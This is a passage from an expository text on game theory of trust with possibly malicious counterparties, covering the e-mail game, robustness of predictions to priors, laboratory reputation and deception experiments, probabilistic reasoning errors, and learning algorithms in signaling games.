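If the unusual type played Tit-for-Tat, the same two players would cooperate almost throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin thought this sensitivity to the choice of type could be useful, because one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how plausible the type behind it is. The guarantee for a patient firm with one-time customers is less sensitive to the prior, since it requires only that the prior include the committed type.

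### The e-mail game

A prediction can also depend on what players believe about each other's beliefs, many levels up. Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with a game about two people whose computers exchange e-mails. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) uses a version that can be solved by hand.

Two partners each decide whether to invest in a project. When the project is sound, each earns 0.4 if both invest, but a lone investor loses 0.6, so a partner should invest only if the other is more than 60% likely to. If everyone knows that the project is sound, there is one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does.

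Now suppose the project is unsound with probability 1/2, in which case investing always loses money. Only the first partner learns whether the project is sound. If it is, her computer automatically sends a message to the second partner. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each partner sees only how many messages their own computer has sent and received.

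The first partner stays out if the project is unsound. If the second partner receives nothing, either the project is unsound, which has probability 1/2, or it is sound and her message got lost, which has probability 1/4. He therefore thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it is unsound, and stays out. If the project is sound but she receives no confirmation, it is twice as likely that her message got lost as that his reply did, so she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that he received nothing and will stay out. She stays out too, although she knows that the project is sound.

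The same calculation applies at every later stage. A player waiting for a reply thinks their own last message is twice as likely to have been lost as the reply, and so expects the other to stay out. Even after 1,000 messages, neither invests, although both know that the project is sound, both know that the other knows this, and so on for hundreds of levels.

Suppose instead that the projects that are not sound are excellent, so that even a lone investor makes money. The reasoning then reverses, and both partners invest however many messages get through. After 20 messages, partners in the two versions have the same beliefs up to about the 20th level, but they must invest in this version and must not invest in the earlier one.

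### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this can happen in almost any game with several reasonable outcomes. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated elimination, where each round removes every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the other players' remaining actions.

Their theorem assumes that payoffs are uncertain enough for every action to be the best one, whatever others do, in some conceivable case. If an action is rationalizable for some type in a model with finitely many types, then for any number of levels of belief, another model has a type whose beliefs are almost identical at all those levels but for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one after further small changes in beliefs.

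This undermines tests that choose between equilibria, because a test that selects one outcome in the original model must select a different one in some models that an observer could not tell apart from it. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that the only safe predictions are those that hold for every rationalizable strategy, and these can be made without the test.

The one-shot trust game meets this standard. A benign party honours trust and a malicious one betrays it whatever they think the user believes, so each type has only one rationalizable action, and the user's decision depends only on p. In the checking game, every action is rationalizable for both the user and a malicious party once the prior exceeds 5%. Beliefs very close to the common prior could therefore make any of these actions the only rationalizable one, so the attack rate of 5% is not a safe prediction. Even fewer predictions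 are robust in repeated games. Weinstein and Yildiz show in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* that any outcome the folk theorem allows is the unique prediction for some slightly different beliefs.

How worrying this is depends on how plausible the slightly different beliefs are. In the e-mail game, they come from a model in which the project had a 50% chance of not being sound in the ordinary way. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris reached a different conclusion by requiring the original payoffs to have a high probability from the start. Under that requirement, some nearby models still lead both partners to stay out, but none leads both to invest.

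Weinstein and Yildiz answer that this requirement makes sense only if there really was an earlier stage with known probabilities. A marketplace with a stable share of malicious sellers would meet that condition, but a government facing a single rival would not. Even in the government's case, someone who uses odd beliefs to predict an odd outcome should be able to explain where those beliefs came from.

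Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects to the assumption that every action might be the best one. In many settings, people have some common knowledge about payoffs, and he calls having to give all of it up "an unnecessarily demanding robustness test". A user who is certain that a benign party would never attack need not consider models in which it might.

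### Decisions that hold for every prior

Some equilibria don't depend on the prior. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (Edalat and Hossein Ghorban, 2018) shows that a set of strategies is an equilibrium for every prior if and only if, for every combination of types, the actions it prescribes would also be an equilibrium if everyone knew those types. If the strategies are an equilibrium for every prior, they are an equilibrium for one that puts all its weight on a single combination of types. Conversely, if no player would gain by changing their action for any combination of types, no player would gain on average either.

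The running example has no such equilibrium, because the user would trust a party known to be benign and decline one known to be malicious, but doesn't know which it is facing. A deposit large enough to keep a swindler honest creates one, because trusting is then the user's best choice whatever the share of swindlers.

This solution still depends on which types are possible, because a party that always betrays ignores the deposit. A deposit of more than 10, payable to the user, protects the user against all three kinds of malice, because the user then gains even if betrayed. But few strangers would agree to deposit ten times the user's gain, and a benign one would also have to trust whoever holds the money.

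Engineers who build systems from many machines often avoid probabilities by planning for the worst case. A system with Byzantine fault tolerance works correctly as long as at most a fixed number f of its machines misbehave, however they coordinate. In the standard setting, this takes at least 3f + 1 machines, so tolerating one malicious machine takes four, and they must exchange messages before every decision.

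The guarantee doesn't depend on a prior, but the choice of f does. If each machine is malicious with probability 2%, independently of the others, the probability that more than one of four is malicious is 0.2%. Paying for four machines instead of one therefore cuts the operator's risk from 2% to 0.2%, although all four are benign in 92% of such systems. If each machine is instead malicious with probability 20%, four machines cut the risk only from 20% to 18%, so the operator needs a much larger system.

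### Ranges, hedges and learning

A user who cannot name a single prior may be able to name a range, but then also needs a rule for choosing an action. The most cautious rule is to judge each option by its worst result across the range. Another is to act only if every prior in the range favours acting.

A range of probabilities can also describe how people bet. Morris's *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* shows that people who fear that others know more will refuse to bet on either side at intermediate odds. Suppose a user thinks a seller is malicious with probability 10%, and half of the people who offer bets on this know the truth. The user's estimate falls to 3.6% if someone offers to bet that the seller is benign, and rises to 25% if someone offers to bet that the seller is malicious. The user will therefore accept neither bet if the odds imply a probability between 3.6% and 25%.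 The user has a definite prior, but an observer could mistake wariness of the other bettor for the lack of one.

A player who has a definite belief about the counterparty can also hedge in case it is wrong. In *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) work out how much the player gives up by hedging. Their simplest example is matching pennies, in which a player wins 1 if both coins show the same side and loses 1 if they don't. Tossing the coin is safe, because it earns 0 on average against any opponent. A player who believes that the opponent always shows tails can earn 1 by showing tails too, but loses 1 if the opponent always shows heads.

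Suppose the player follows the belief with probability λ and otherwise tosses the coin. If the belief is right, the player earns 1 − λ less than the best possible result. If it is completely wrong, the player earns 1 + λ less. No strategy can improve on this trade-off, because a player who comes within 1 − λ of the best result against tails must show heads at most (1 − λ)/2 of the time, and so earns −λ or less against an opponent who always shows heads. Li and colleagues prove similar limits for a broad class of games, and test the idea in a simulation of rangers protecting elephants from poachers.

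In matching pennies, hedging is useful only if the player doesn't know how reliable the belief is. If the belief is right more than half the time and completely wrong otherwise, always following it gives the highest average payoff.

A user who deals with many parties can instead learn the prior. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, model players who meet repeatedly without knowing how common each type is. The players may start with different priors, and each chooses what is best for the current round alone. After each round, everyone sees everyone's type. The players may also be averse to the risk from not knowing whom they face in the current round and the risk from not knowing the true distribution of types.

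Tao and Xu prove that, under suitable conditions, each round has exactly one equilibrium. Over the rounds, it approaches the equilibrium the players would reach if they knew the true distribution, and they bound the distance between the two after any given number of rounds. The players can treat the two risks separately or combine them into a single forecast, which is easier to compute. The difference between these methods disappears with experience.

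Learning can bring very different priors together quickly. Suppose one user initially estimates that 2% of parties are malicious, with the weight of 50 past cases, and another estimates 20%, with the weight of 5. After both see the types of 100 parties, of whom 5 are malicious, their estimates are 4% and 5.7%, and both users trust.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that types become public. In the trust and checking games, users see only conduct, so the share of malicious counterparties can stay hidden however long the record is.

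### One user with a range of priors

Suppose a user in the running example deals with each counterparty only once and knows only that p is between 2% and 20%. On average, trusting earns 0.8 if p is 2% and loses 1 if p is 20%.

The user might try to reduce the range to a single prior by averaging over it, but the average depends on how the values are weighted. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 11%, and the user declines. If every doubling of p is equally likely, so that p is as likely to lie between 2% and 4% as between 4% and 8%, the average is 7.8%, and the user trusts. Both weightings are equally natural, so knowing only the range doesn't settle the decision.

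A user who wants to hedge can trust with a probability chosen to limit regret, the shortfall from the best decision for the true p. Trusting 44% of the time gives a regret of 0.44 at both ends of the range, and any other probability increases the regret at one end.

The user could estimate p by first making 30 deals with different strangers at a hundredth of the usual stakes, losing 0.3 in total on average even if p is 20%. Malicious parties who will never meet the user again have no reason to wait, so they betray at small stakes too. If the user then trusts strangers at the usual stakes only after two or fewer betrayals, the decision is right 98% of the time when p is 2% and 96% when p is 20%.

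| Approach | Decision | Average per deal if p is 2% | Average per deal if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior, all values equally likely | Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Single prior, all doublings equally likely | Trust | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| Worst case in the range | Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge to limit regret | Trust 44% of the time | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Learn from 30 small deals | Trust after two betrayals or fewer | 0.78 | −0.04 |
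| Deposit of more than 10, payable to the user | Trust | At least 1 | At least 1 |

The averages for learning leave out the cost of the small deals. Learning does almost as well as knowing p, but only for a user with many similar deals ahead. A user with only one deal, such as a government signing a single treaty, cannot use it. For that user, the choice among the other approaches depends mainly on how bad the worst outcome would be and whether the counterparty will agree to a deposit.

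The range may also not matter. In the checking game, a binding promise to check just over a quarter of encounters is worthwhile at every prior between 2% and 20%, so the user can make it without knowing where in that range p lies. But the user does need to know whether the risk of being caught deters malicious parties. If it doesn't and p is 20%, the same policy costs 16 per encounter, while checking every time costs 5.

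### When the population sets the prior

The models above treat the shares of types as given, but the shares may respond to how well each type does. *Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) studies this with a trust game whose types are vengeful and unvengeful rather than malicious and benign. The first player can trust the second or walk away, which leaves both with 0. If the second player honours the trust, each gets 1. If the second player betrays it, the first loses 1 and the second gets 2. A vengeful first player then gives up some of their own payoff to harm the betrayer.

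Suppose a vengeful player gives up 1 to inflict a loss of 2 on anyone who betrays them. Betrayal then gains the betrayer nothing, so anyone who recognises a vengeful player will honour their trust. But people see only an imperfect sign of who is vengeful, and they sometimes betray by accident. With fixed shares of vengeful and non-vengeful players, Friedman and Singh find seven families of perfect Bayesian equilibria.

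In the model, the types that earn more, not counting the satisfaction of revenge, then become more common. If everyone honours trust except by accident, vengeful players do worse because they give up some of their earnings to punish the accidents. Their share falls until it becomes profitable to betray people who look unvengeful. Vengeful players look that way less often, so they are betrayed less often. Only two equilibria survive in the long run. In one, everyone is unvengeful and nobody gains from trust. In the other, both types survive with equal earnings and share the gains from trust.

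The same reasoning can give the prior in the checking game. Suppose parties can choose between honest trade, which earns 20 per encounter, and malice. When fewer than 5% of parties are malicious, malice earns 50, so honest parties switch to it. When more than 5% are malicious, malice earns nothing on average, so some malicious parties go back to honest trade. The malicious share therefore settles at 5%, where the user checks 15% of the time and honest trade and malice both earn 20.

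In such a market, p depends on the user's own payoffs. If a check cost 2 instead of 5, the malicious share would settle at 2%. If unchecked attacks did half as much damage, it would settle at 10%, because users would put up with more attacks.

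## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory, the experimenter can choose what share of counterparties is malicious, which nobody can be sure of in a market. One method is to pay some participants more for honouring trust and others more for betraying it, and to announce how common each kind is. Another is to have a computer play the benign party. Economists call such players induced types. Because the experimenter knows the prior and the payoffs, they can calculate the equilibrium and compare it with what people do.

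### The lending game

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, began this line of research with a game in which one borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower who gets a loan either repays or defaults. Everyone sees what happened in earlier periods. Ordinary borrowers earn most by defaulting, less by repaying and least when nobody lends, so they are the self-interested malicious type of the trust game. Other borrowers earn most by repaying. The lenders knew the share of ordinary borrowers, which was 90% in one design and 67% in another.

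Camerer and Weigelt compared the results with the game's sequential equilibrium, a slightly stricter version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In that equilibrium, ordinary borrowers, like the malicious type in the repeated trust game, repay at first and default more often as the end approaches. After many repetitions of the eight-period game, participants behaved roughly this way. But ordinary borrowers kept repaying for longer than the equilibrium predicts, and some lenders lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, which never happens in the equilibrium.

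The extra honesty makes sense if lenders came to the laboratory with their own beliefs about borrowers. Besides the borrowers whose payoffs favoured repaying, lenders seemed to expect 17% of the others to act the same way. Camerer and Weigelt called this a "homemade" prior. A lender who hears that 10% of borrowers are honest then acts as if the figure were 25%, since 0.10 + 0.17 × 0.90 = 0.253. Ordinary borrowers can exploit this trust by putting off their first default. Similarly, in the chain-store example, raising the prior from 10% to 25% would make a weak chain start to waver with two towns left instead of four.

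The same homemade prior of about 17% fitted the design in which a third of the borrowers had honest payoffs. Camerer and Weigelt then ran sessions in which every borrower earned more by defaulting. If this had been common knowledge, nobody should have lent in any period. People lent anyway, and a prior of about 17% again gave the best fit.

### When the payoffs change

Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a six-period version in which the same lender faced the same borrower throughout. With Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, they got similar results. They then reduced what an ordinary borrower gained by defaulting.

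The theory predicts, oddly, that this smaller temptation to betray should make users less trusting and leave the counterparty's behavior unchanged. In the two-round trust game, where betrayal pays 3, the user has to trust with probability 2/3 in the second round to keep the malicious type indifferent. If betrayal paid only 2, a probability of 1/2 would be enough, because 1 + (1/2) × 2 = 2. The participants responded systematically to the new payoffs, but in the opposite direction to the prediction.

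The finding that heavier penalties do not reduce attacks in the checking game rests on the same logic. Neral and Ochs did not study checks, but their result is a reason to distrust such predictions. A lender may simply feel safer when the borrower has less to gain by cheating.

The homemade prior does not rescue the theory. Camerer and Weigelt had calculated their 17% from the period in which borrowers first defaulted in noticeable numbers, which uses only a small part of the data. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, fitted the model to all the decisions in the last two thirds of each experiment, allowing for random mistakes. These are the homemade priors he found:

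| Experiment | Homemade prior |
|---|---|
| Camerer and Weigelt, no borrowers with honest payoffs | 20% |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 10% with honest payoffs | 19% |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 33% with honest payoffs | 7% |
| Neral and Ochs, same payoffs as the row above | 6% |
| Neral and Ochs, smaller gain from default | 30% |

A belief that people bring to the experiment should not jump from 6% to 30% because the experimenter changed one payoff. Even two experiments with identical rules, both using the design without honest payoffs, gave very different figures, 19% and 55%.

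Schmidt's estimates support the idea that participants build reputations. Every reputation model that included a homemade prior fitted much better than a simple alternative in which everyone acts with fixed probabilities whatever has happened so far. In the design without honest payoffs, the theory without a homemade prior fitted no better than treating each decision as a coin toss.

The lenders' extra trust may also have been correct, since a borrower whom the experimenter pays to default may still prefer to repay. Schmidt tested a version of the model in which the share of ordinary borrowers who actually behave honestly equals the share that lenders expect, and he could not reject it in 11 of 15 experiments.

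Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) studied the chain-store game itself in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, with eight periods and a different rival in each. Weak chains often fought all the early entrants, whether or not the experimenters had included any tough chains. But several details of the results contradicted Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, and according to Schmidt, homemade priors would not explain them.

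Bruttel and Glöckner object that we can learn little about real price wars from the chains' very simple choice between fighting and sharing. A classroom experiment with several markets gave mixed evidence on whether incumbents drove rivals out. Bruttel and Glöckner concluded that economists still lacked an experimental design that reliably produces predatory pricing.

### Trusting players with a bad record

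In reputation theory, people cooperate because they are unsure of each other's types. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* by removing much of the doubt. They recruited 264 students to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the opener moved first and the responder saw that move before replying. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector got 12 and the other player got nothing. The experimenters did not assign types to the players.

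Everyone played five of these games against different opponents, then five more against new ones. In half the sessions, openers in the second set could see everything the responder had done in the first. Responders did not know this in advance, so they had no reason to make their records look good.

A responder who had taken the 12 in an earlier game was evidently not committed to Tit-for-Tat. The theory predicts that both sides will then defect from the start, so letting openers read the record should sharply reduce cooperation. Instead, openers who could read it cooperated in 61% of rounds, compared with 53% for those who could not, though an increase this small could be due to chance. Openers were more trusting when they saw a good record but no less trusting when they saw a bad one.

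Cox and colleagues suggest that players guess how many rounds the other will go on cooperating, rather than reasoning about types, and weigh the risk of defecting too late against the gain from defecting first. In a ten-round game, someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to start defecting in any round will cooperate until the second-last round.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether people cooperate to build a reputation. Kagel and McGee had teams of two play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and read the messages between team-mates. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same, and showed no sign of wanting to pass for an irrational type. But Reuben and Suetens, who let responders make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last, found that a third to two thirds of the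 cooperative ones were protecting a reputation. People may therefore behave as the theory predicts for several reasons, only some of which disappear when a record becomes public.

### Truth until the key moment

David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel built an experiment around a German tactic from the Second World War. After gaining control of a Soviet spy network called the Red Orchestra, the Germans kept its radios running and at first sent Moscow accurate information, presumably to preserve its trust until a lie would matter most. The experiment used a version of Sobel's game between a receiver and an adviser who may be an enemy.

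In the experiment, 417 participants in Paris, mostly undergraduates, played for 20 periods. As in Morris's advice game, the sender announced whether the right answer was 0 or 1, the receiver picked a number between them, and a human sender gained whatever the receiver lost. The receiver then learned whether the message had been true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

Each participant played five games of 20 periods, with a new partner for each game. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The others were participants, so the prior probability of malice was 80%. The experimenters gave each human sender 9, 10 or 11 lies to use in a game. Receivers knew the shares of machine and human senders, and that human senders lied in about half of the periods. In the main version, receivers did not know how the senders earned their money.

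In the only sequential equilibrium, a human sender is indifferent about when to tell the first lie. Senders who have not yet lied do so with probability 48% in the first period, 46% in the second, 39% in the third and 20% in the fourth, and all those who remain lie in the fifth. The share who tell the truth four times and then lie is

0.52 × 0.54 × 0.61 × 0.80 ≈ 14%

If more senders told the truth until the key period and then lied, receivers would expect it and distrust them in that period. A receiver who has heard four true messages should put the probability of a lie in the fifth at 0.8 × 0.14 / (0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2), or about 35%. In the fourth period, the same receiver should have put the probability of a lie at only 8%.

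Of the human senders, 28% waited until the key period to lie, twice the predicted share. Over the first five periods, they earned 361 points on average, while those who lied earlier earned 292. But in a mixed equilibrium, every tactic in use should have the same expected payoff.

The tactic worked because most receivers did not anticipate it. Of those who had heard four true messages, 57% trusted the sender more and more, up to and including the key period. Only 24% grew more trusting and then turned cautious in the fifth period, as the equilibrium requires. These cautious receivers expected to earn 695 points over the five periods, against 615 for the trusting ones. Receivers did understand that a lie exposed a human sender, and after one they mostly ignored the messages and chose numbers near the middle.

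### Coarse reasoning

Ettinger and Jehiel explain these results with analogy-based equilibrium, which Jehiel developed earlier. In this theory, a player groups situations together and expects the other side to behave in each of them as it does on average across the group. The player otherwise reasons correctly and updates by Bayes' rule.

A coarse receiver knows that human senders lie half the time overall and assumes that this rate holds in every period, whatever the stakes. Each true message therefore halves the odds that the sender is human, from 4 to 1 at the start to 1 to 4 after four true messages. The receiver then thinks the sender is human with a probability of 20%, and puts the risk of a lie in the key period at half of that, or 10%. If a quarter of human senders wait until that period to lie and the rest lie at random, the real risk is 50%.

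Coarse senders make a similar mistake. They do not notice that telling the truth now makes receivers more trusting later, so they might as well lie at random. By chance, one in 32 of them will tell four truths and then a lie. If a quarter of participants are fully rational and the rest are coarse, about 27% of senders should use this tactic (0.25 + 0.75/32).

Ettinger and Jehiel chose the figure of one quarter because it matched the senders' behaviour, so the good fit there is no surprise. The better evidence is that about a quarter of receivers also turned cautious. In one version, they also asked receivers to estimate the chance that they faced a machine. A true message in the key period reassured the trusting receivers no more than one in the period before, as would be expected if they thought all periods were alike.

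The theories also make different predictions about what happens when the rules change:

| Version | Equilibrium | Coarse reasoning | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 14% | 27% | 28% |
| Only 10% of senders are machines | 7.5% | 27% | 25% |
| Key period counts ten times as much | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| Receivers know the senders' payoffs | 14% | 27% | 19% |
| Game ends after the key period | 14% | 27% | 5% |

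The second row is the clearest evidence for coarse reasoning. With fewer truthful machines, receivers have less reason to believe anyone, so the tactic should become rarer in equilibrium, but senders hardly changed their behaviour. In the third row, the observed rate of 19% is very close to the equilibrium figure, but the rate fell from 28% where the equilibrium predicts a rise. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that a larger key period attracts the receivers' attention, which makes senders less confident of fooling them.

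Neither theory explains the last row. Both imply that the 15 periods after the key one should not affect how many senders use the tactic, but the tactic almost disappeared when those periods were removed. Human senders seemed to lie at random, and receivers were more wary throughout. Senders in this version also had no fixed stock of lies, but that is unlikely to be the reason, because 28% of senders used the tactic in a 20-period version without a fixed stock. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that they have no good explanation for these sessions. People may reason differently about a shorter and simpler game.

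Receivers learned mainly by falling for the tactic. In the last two games of the main version, 30% of those who had already met a sender who used it were cautious in the key period, compared with 3% of those who had not. Receivers who knew the senders' payoffs learned faster, and 57% of those who had met such a sender were cautious. In those sessions, the tactic earned clearly more than early lies in the first two games and about the same in the last three. A malicious party that wants to keep using the tactic therefore needs new victims who have not heard from the old ones. Ettinger and Jehiel point out that in the real world, inexperienced people keep replacing experienced ones.

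*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) places analogy-based equilibrium in a family of theories in which people respond to coarse or mistaken beliefs. Most of these theories still assume that the beliefs are correct apart from being coarse. This was plausible in the Paris experiment, because the researchers told receivers how often human senders lied. A user rarely knows this about an unfamiliar counterparty, and the paper develops an approach that does not require beliefs to be correct in this way.

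### Lies that nobody can prove

Receivers in Paris always found out whether a message had been true, but in Tergiman and Villeval's experiment a lie could go undetected. A participant acting as project manager receives three cards, each of which has a star with probability 1/2, and tells an investor how many stars there are. If the investor puts money in, one of the three cards is drawn at random, and the project succeeds if it has a star. The investor sees only that card.

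A manager who claims three stars is certain to be exposed if they have none, and is exposed two times in three if they have one. But a manager with zero or one star can claim two without any risk of being caught, because that claim fits either outcome.

Over 92% of participants in the manager's role lied at least once. When managers met a new investor every period, up to 97% of those who lied told lies that the draw could expose. When pairs stayed together, investors often refused to deal again with a manager they had caught. The riskiest lies then practically disappeared, but lies that the draw could not expose were as common as before. Managers who told only those lies escaped punishment and earned more.

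Investors could have learned more from the record as a whole. An honest manager has fewer than two stars half the time and says so. A manager who tells a deniable lie whenever that happens always claims two or three stars. Five such claims in a row multiply the odds that the manager is this kind of liar rather than an honest one by 2⁵, or 32, even if no card has contradicted a claim. A manager who lies less regularly is harder to spot. Investors still earned more than in sessions where managers could not make announcements, because some claims were true and helped them decide.

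### What an induced type controls

When the benign party is a machine, the experimenter knows how it will behave. Ettinger and Jehiel could therefore calculate that a careful receiver should assign a 35% probability to a lie in the key period, and show that most receivers underestimated this risk. Researchers can seldom make this comparison with field data, because nobody knows the true share of malicious parties or what each of them would have done.

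Payments give an experimenter only partial control over participants' incentives, because a participant may also dislike lying, feel obliged to repay a loan or enjoy outwitting a stranger. The other players know this, so they may doubt the prior that the experimenter announces, as Camerer and Weigelt's lenders apparently did. An observer may be unable to tell a lender with a homemade prior of 17% from one who accepts the announced prior but reasons badly about it.

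Malicious types were also very common in these experiments, making up at least two thirds of the borrowers in the lending game and 80% or 90% of the senders in Paris. At a prior of 1%, an experimenter would need about a hundred senders to get one malicious sender on average. We therefore learn little from these results about whether users stay alert when malice is rare. The results also cannot show how common malice is elsewhere, because the students who lied, for average earnings of about €15, were assigned that role by the experimenter.

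### How people weigh priors and evidence

Even a person who knows the correct prior may use it badly. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews several decades of experiments on this, most of which use coloured chips or balls drawn from containers. In a typical problem, one urn holds 70% red chips and another holds 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones from it. Most people say there is a 70% or 80% probability that it is the mostly red urn, but the correct answer is 97%.

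Benjamin summarises such errors with a modified version of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (prior odds)ᵈ × (likelihood ratio)ᶜ

A person who follows Bayes' rule has c = 1 for the evidence and d = 1 for the prior. An exponent below 1 means that the person gives that factor too little weight. Economists call a d below 1 base-rate neglect. In experiments where evidence arrives piece by piece, c averaged about 0.53 and d about 0.88, so people underweight both the evidence and the prior, and the evidence more. In several studies, a third to a half of participants did not change their estimate at all after a new signal.

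These averages would change the user's decision in the running example. The warning sign should raise a prior of 1% to 17%, but a person with the average exponents would raise it to only about 8% and go on trusting. Results differ widely between studies, and the error can also go the other way. Someone who gave the sign full weight but the prior only half weight would arrive at 67%.

Small errors add up when a person updates many times. With d = 0.88, each new signal shrinks the weight of everything before it. After ten signals, the original prior has only 28% of the weight it should have, since 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28. The user's confidence also levels off. If each honest deal is twice as likely from a benign party as from a malicious one, a user who follows Bayes' rule becomes practically certain after 20 of them, but one with the average exponents never gets much above 95%. Similarly, the Paris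 receivers still chose numbers at least 0.06 away from the message on average after 15 or 18 true messages.

Experience does not always correct these errors. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave participants repeated feedback on a problem in which most mistakes come from neglecting the base rate, and the mistakes persisted. The Paris receivers did learn from being fooled, perhaps because they could see exactly what went wrong after a lie in the key period, while a wrong probability becomes apparent only over many cases.

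A malicious party that wants to build a reputation also has to predict how the user's beliefs will change. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested how well people do this. When two people start from the same prior, each correctly expects that new evidence will not, on average, move the other's belief in either direction. When their priors differ, each expects the evidence to bring the other closer to his or her own view, which is also reasonable. But their predictions depend too little on the quality of the evidence. A malicious party that reasons like this would overestimate the effect of minor good conduct, or underestimate the effect of a convincing signal.

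## Simulations and trained agents

People who play these games in a laboratory often weigh evidence badly, even when they know the rules. A computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly, so researchers use programs to solve games too long to work out by hand and to train agents to play them. The researcher still decides what the malicious type wants and how common it is. The results show what follows from those choices, but not whether real parties resemble the simulated ones.

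### Beliefs run forward, strategies run backward

An intruder can spend months inside a company's network while behaving like an ordinary employee. Huang and Zhu model this in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (2018) as a multistage game between a defender and a user who is either legitimate or an attacker. At one stage the user may ask for wider access, which the defender can permit or restrict. Granting it helps her if the user is legitimate and harms her otherwise. Both types can make the same requests, so she has to update her belief gradually, after each one.

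The defender can also have private information, such as how strong her security is or which staff profiles she has faked. A legitimate user has no reason to write to an employee who doesn't exist, so a message to one reveals an attacker.

In such a game, the defender's belief at stage three depends on her belief at stage two and on how often each type takes a given action there, so beliefs have to be calculated from the first stage to the last. Strategies have to be calculated in the opposite order, because an attacker's best action at stage two depends on what wider access will be worth at stage three. Since each calculation needs the result of the other, Huang and Zhu start with a guess about the beliefs at every stage, solve for the strategies, recalculate the beliefs from those strategies, and repeat until neither changes.

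This can fail in the two-round trust game with a prior of 18%. If the calculation starts by assuming a posterior of 18% after an honest first deal, every malicious party betrays at once, and the recalculated posterior is zero. With a posterior of zero, every malicious party waits for the second deal, and the posterior returns to 18%. The calculation alternates between zero and 18% and never reaches the equilibrium posterior of 10%.

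Huang and Zhu write that if their procedure doesn't settle, no equilibrium exists. The trust game is a counterexample, since it has an equilibrium that the procedure keeps jumping over.

The size of the game is another obstacle. If each side has three possible actions, one stage has 9 possible outcomes and five stages have 59,049. Huang and Zhu therefore summarise the history in a state, such as the user's current access level, and let strategies depend on the state instead of the full history. As a result, two users who reached the same access level by different routes get the same treatment, even if one route was more suspicious. Huang and Zhu's case study is a three-stage attack on a chemical plant that starts with an email and ends at the plant's sensors. They leave the payoffs as symbols and report no solution.

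### Whether learners find the equilibrium

An agent can learn by shifting towards the actions that currently give it higher payoffs, without solving the game. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) tests whether two players who both learn this way reach an equilibrium. Three of its four methods (projected gradient ascent, mirror ascent and optimistic mirror ascent) calculate exactly which actions would give higher payoffs. The fourth, proximal policy optimisation, is a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates this from 512 sampled plays per round. The researchers ran each method 50 times from starting strategies near an equilibrium and 50 times from random ones.

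The methods did well when the equilibrium was strict, meaning that each type has a single best signal and the receiver has a single best response to every signal. In games with only one such equilibrium, all but one of the runs reached it, typically within about 20 rounds.

They did much worse in a one-encounter version of Kreps and Wilson's chain-store game. The chain has a 60% chance of being weak and a 40% chance of being tough. It shares the market or fights, and the rival then stays or leaves. A weak chain earns 2 by sharing with a rival that stays. If it fights, it earns 1 when the rival stays and 4 when the rival leaves. The rival gains 1 by staying against a weak chain and loses 1 by staying against a tough one. In the only equilibrium, a weak chain fights two-thirds of the time, and a rival that sees a fight stays two-thirds of the time.

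Three of the four methods did not reach this equilibrium in any run, and their strategies kept changing until the end. This is probably because each player keeps adjusting to the other. If weak chains fight too often, rivals learn to stay, so fighting stops being worthwhile and weak chains fight less. A fight then suggests a tough chain, so rivals learn to leave and fighting becomes worthwhile again. The same overshooting is possible in the checking game. The fourth method, optimistic mirror ascent, reached the equilibrium in every run. It takes an extra step in the direction of the latest change, which amounts to predicting the next one.

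This is a serious limitation for games with a malicious imitator, because the equilibria of the checking game, the audit game and the repeated trust game are often mixed in the same way. Ordinary learning methods may therefore fail in games where malicious parties sometimes pass for benign ones.

Sahitaj and colleagues also extended the chain-store game to four types. Each of the three tough types fights in its own way, and the weak chain can imitate any of them. In equilibrium, the weak chain shares a third of the time and uses each way of fighting two-ninths of the time. Again, only the optimistic method succeeded. From nearby starting points, it typically took almost 10,000 rounds, compared with about 40 in the two-type game. From random starting points, 18% of runs were still far from the equilibrium after 12,000 rounds.

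In a game with both a pooling and a separating equilibrium, every run reached one of them, but the starting strategies determined which. A converged simulation is therefore poor evidence that its outcome is the only one possible. The programs also need an off-path belief for signals that nobody sends, and they assume that the receiver keeps the prior.

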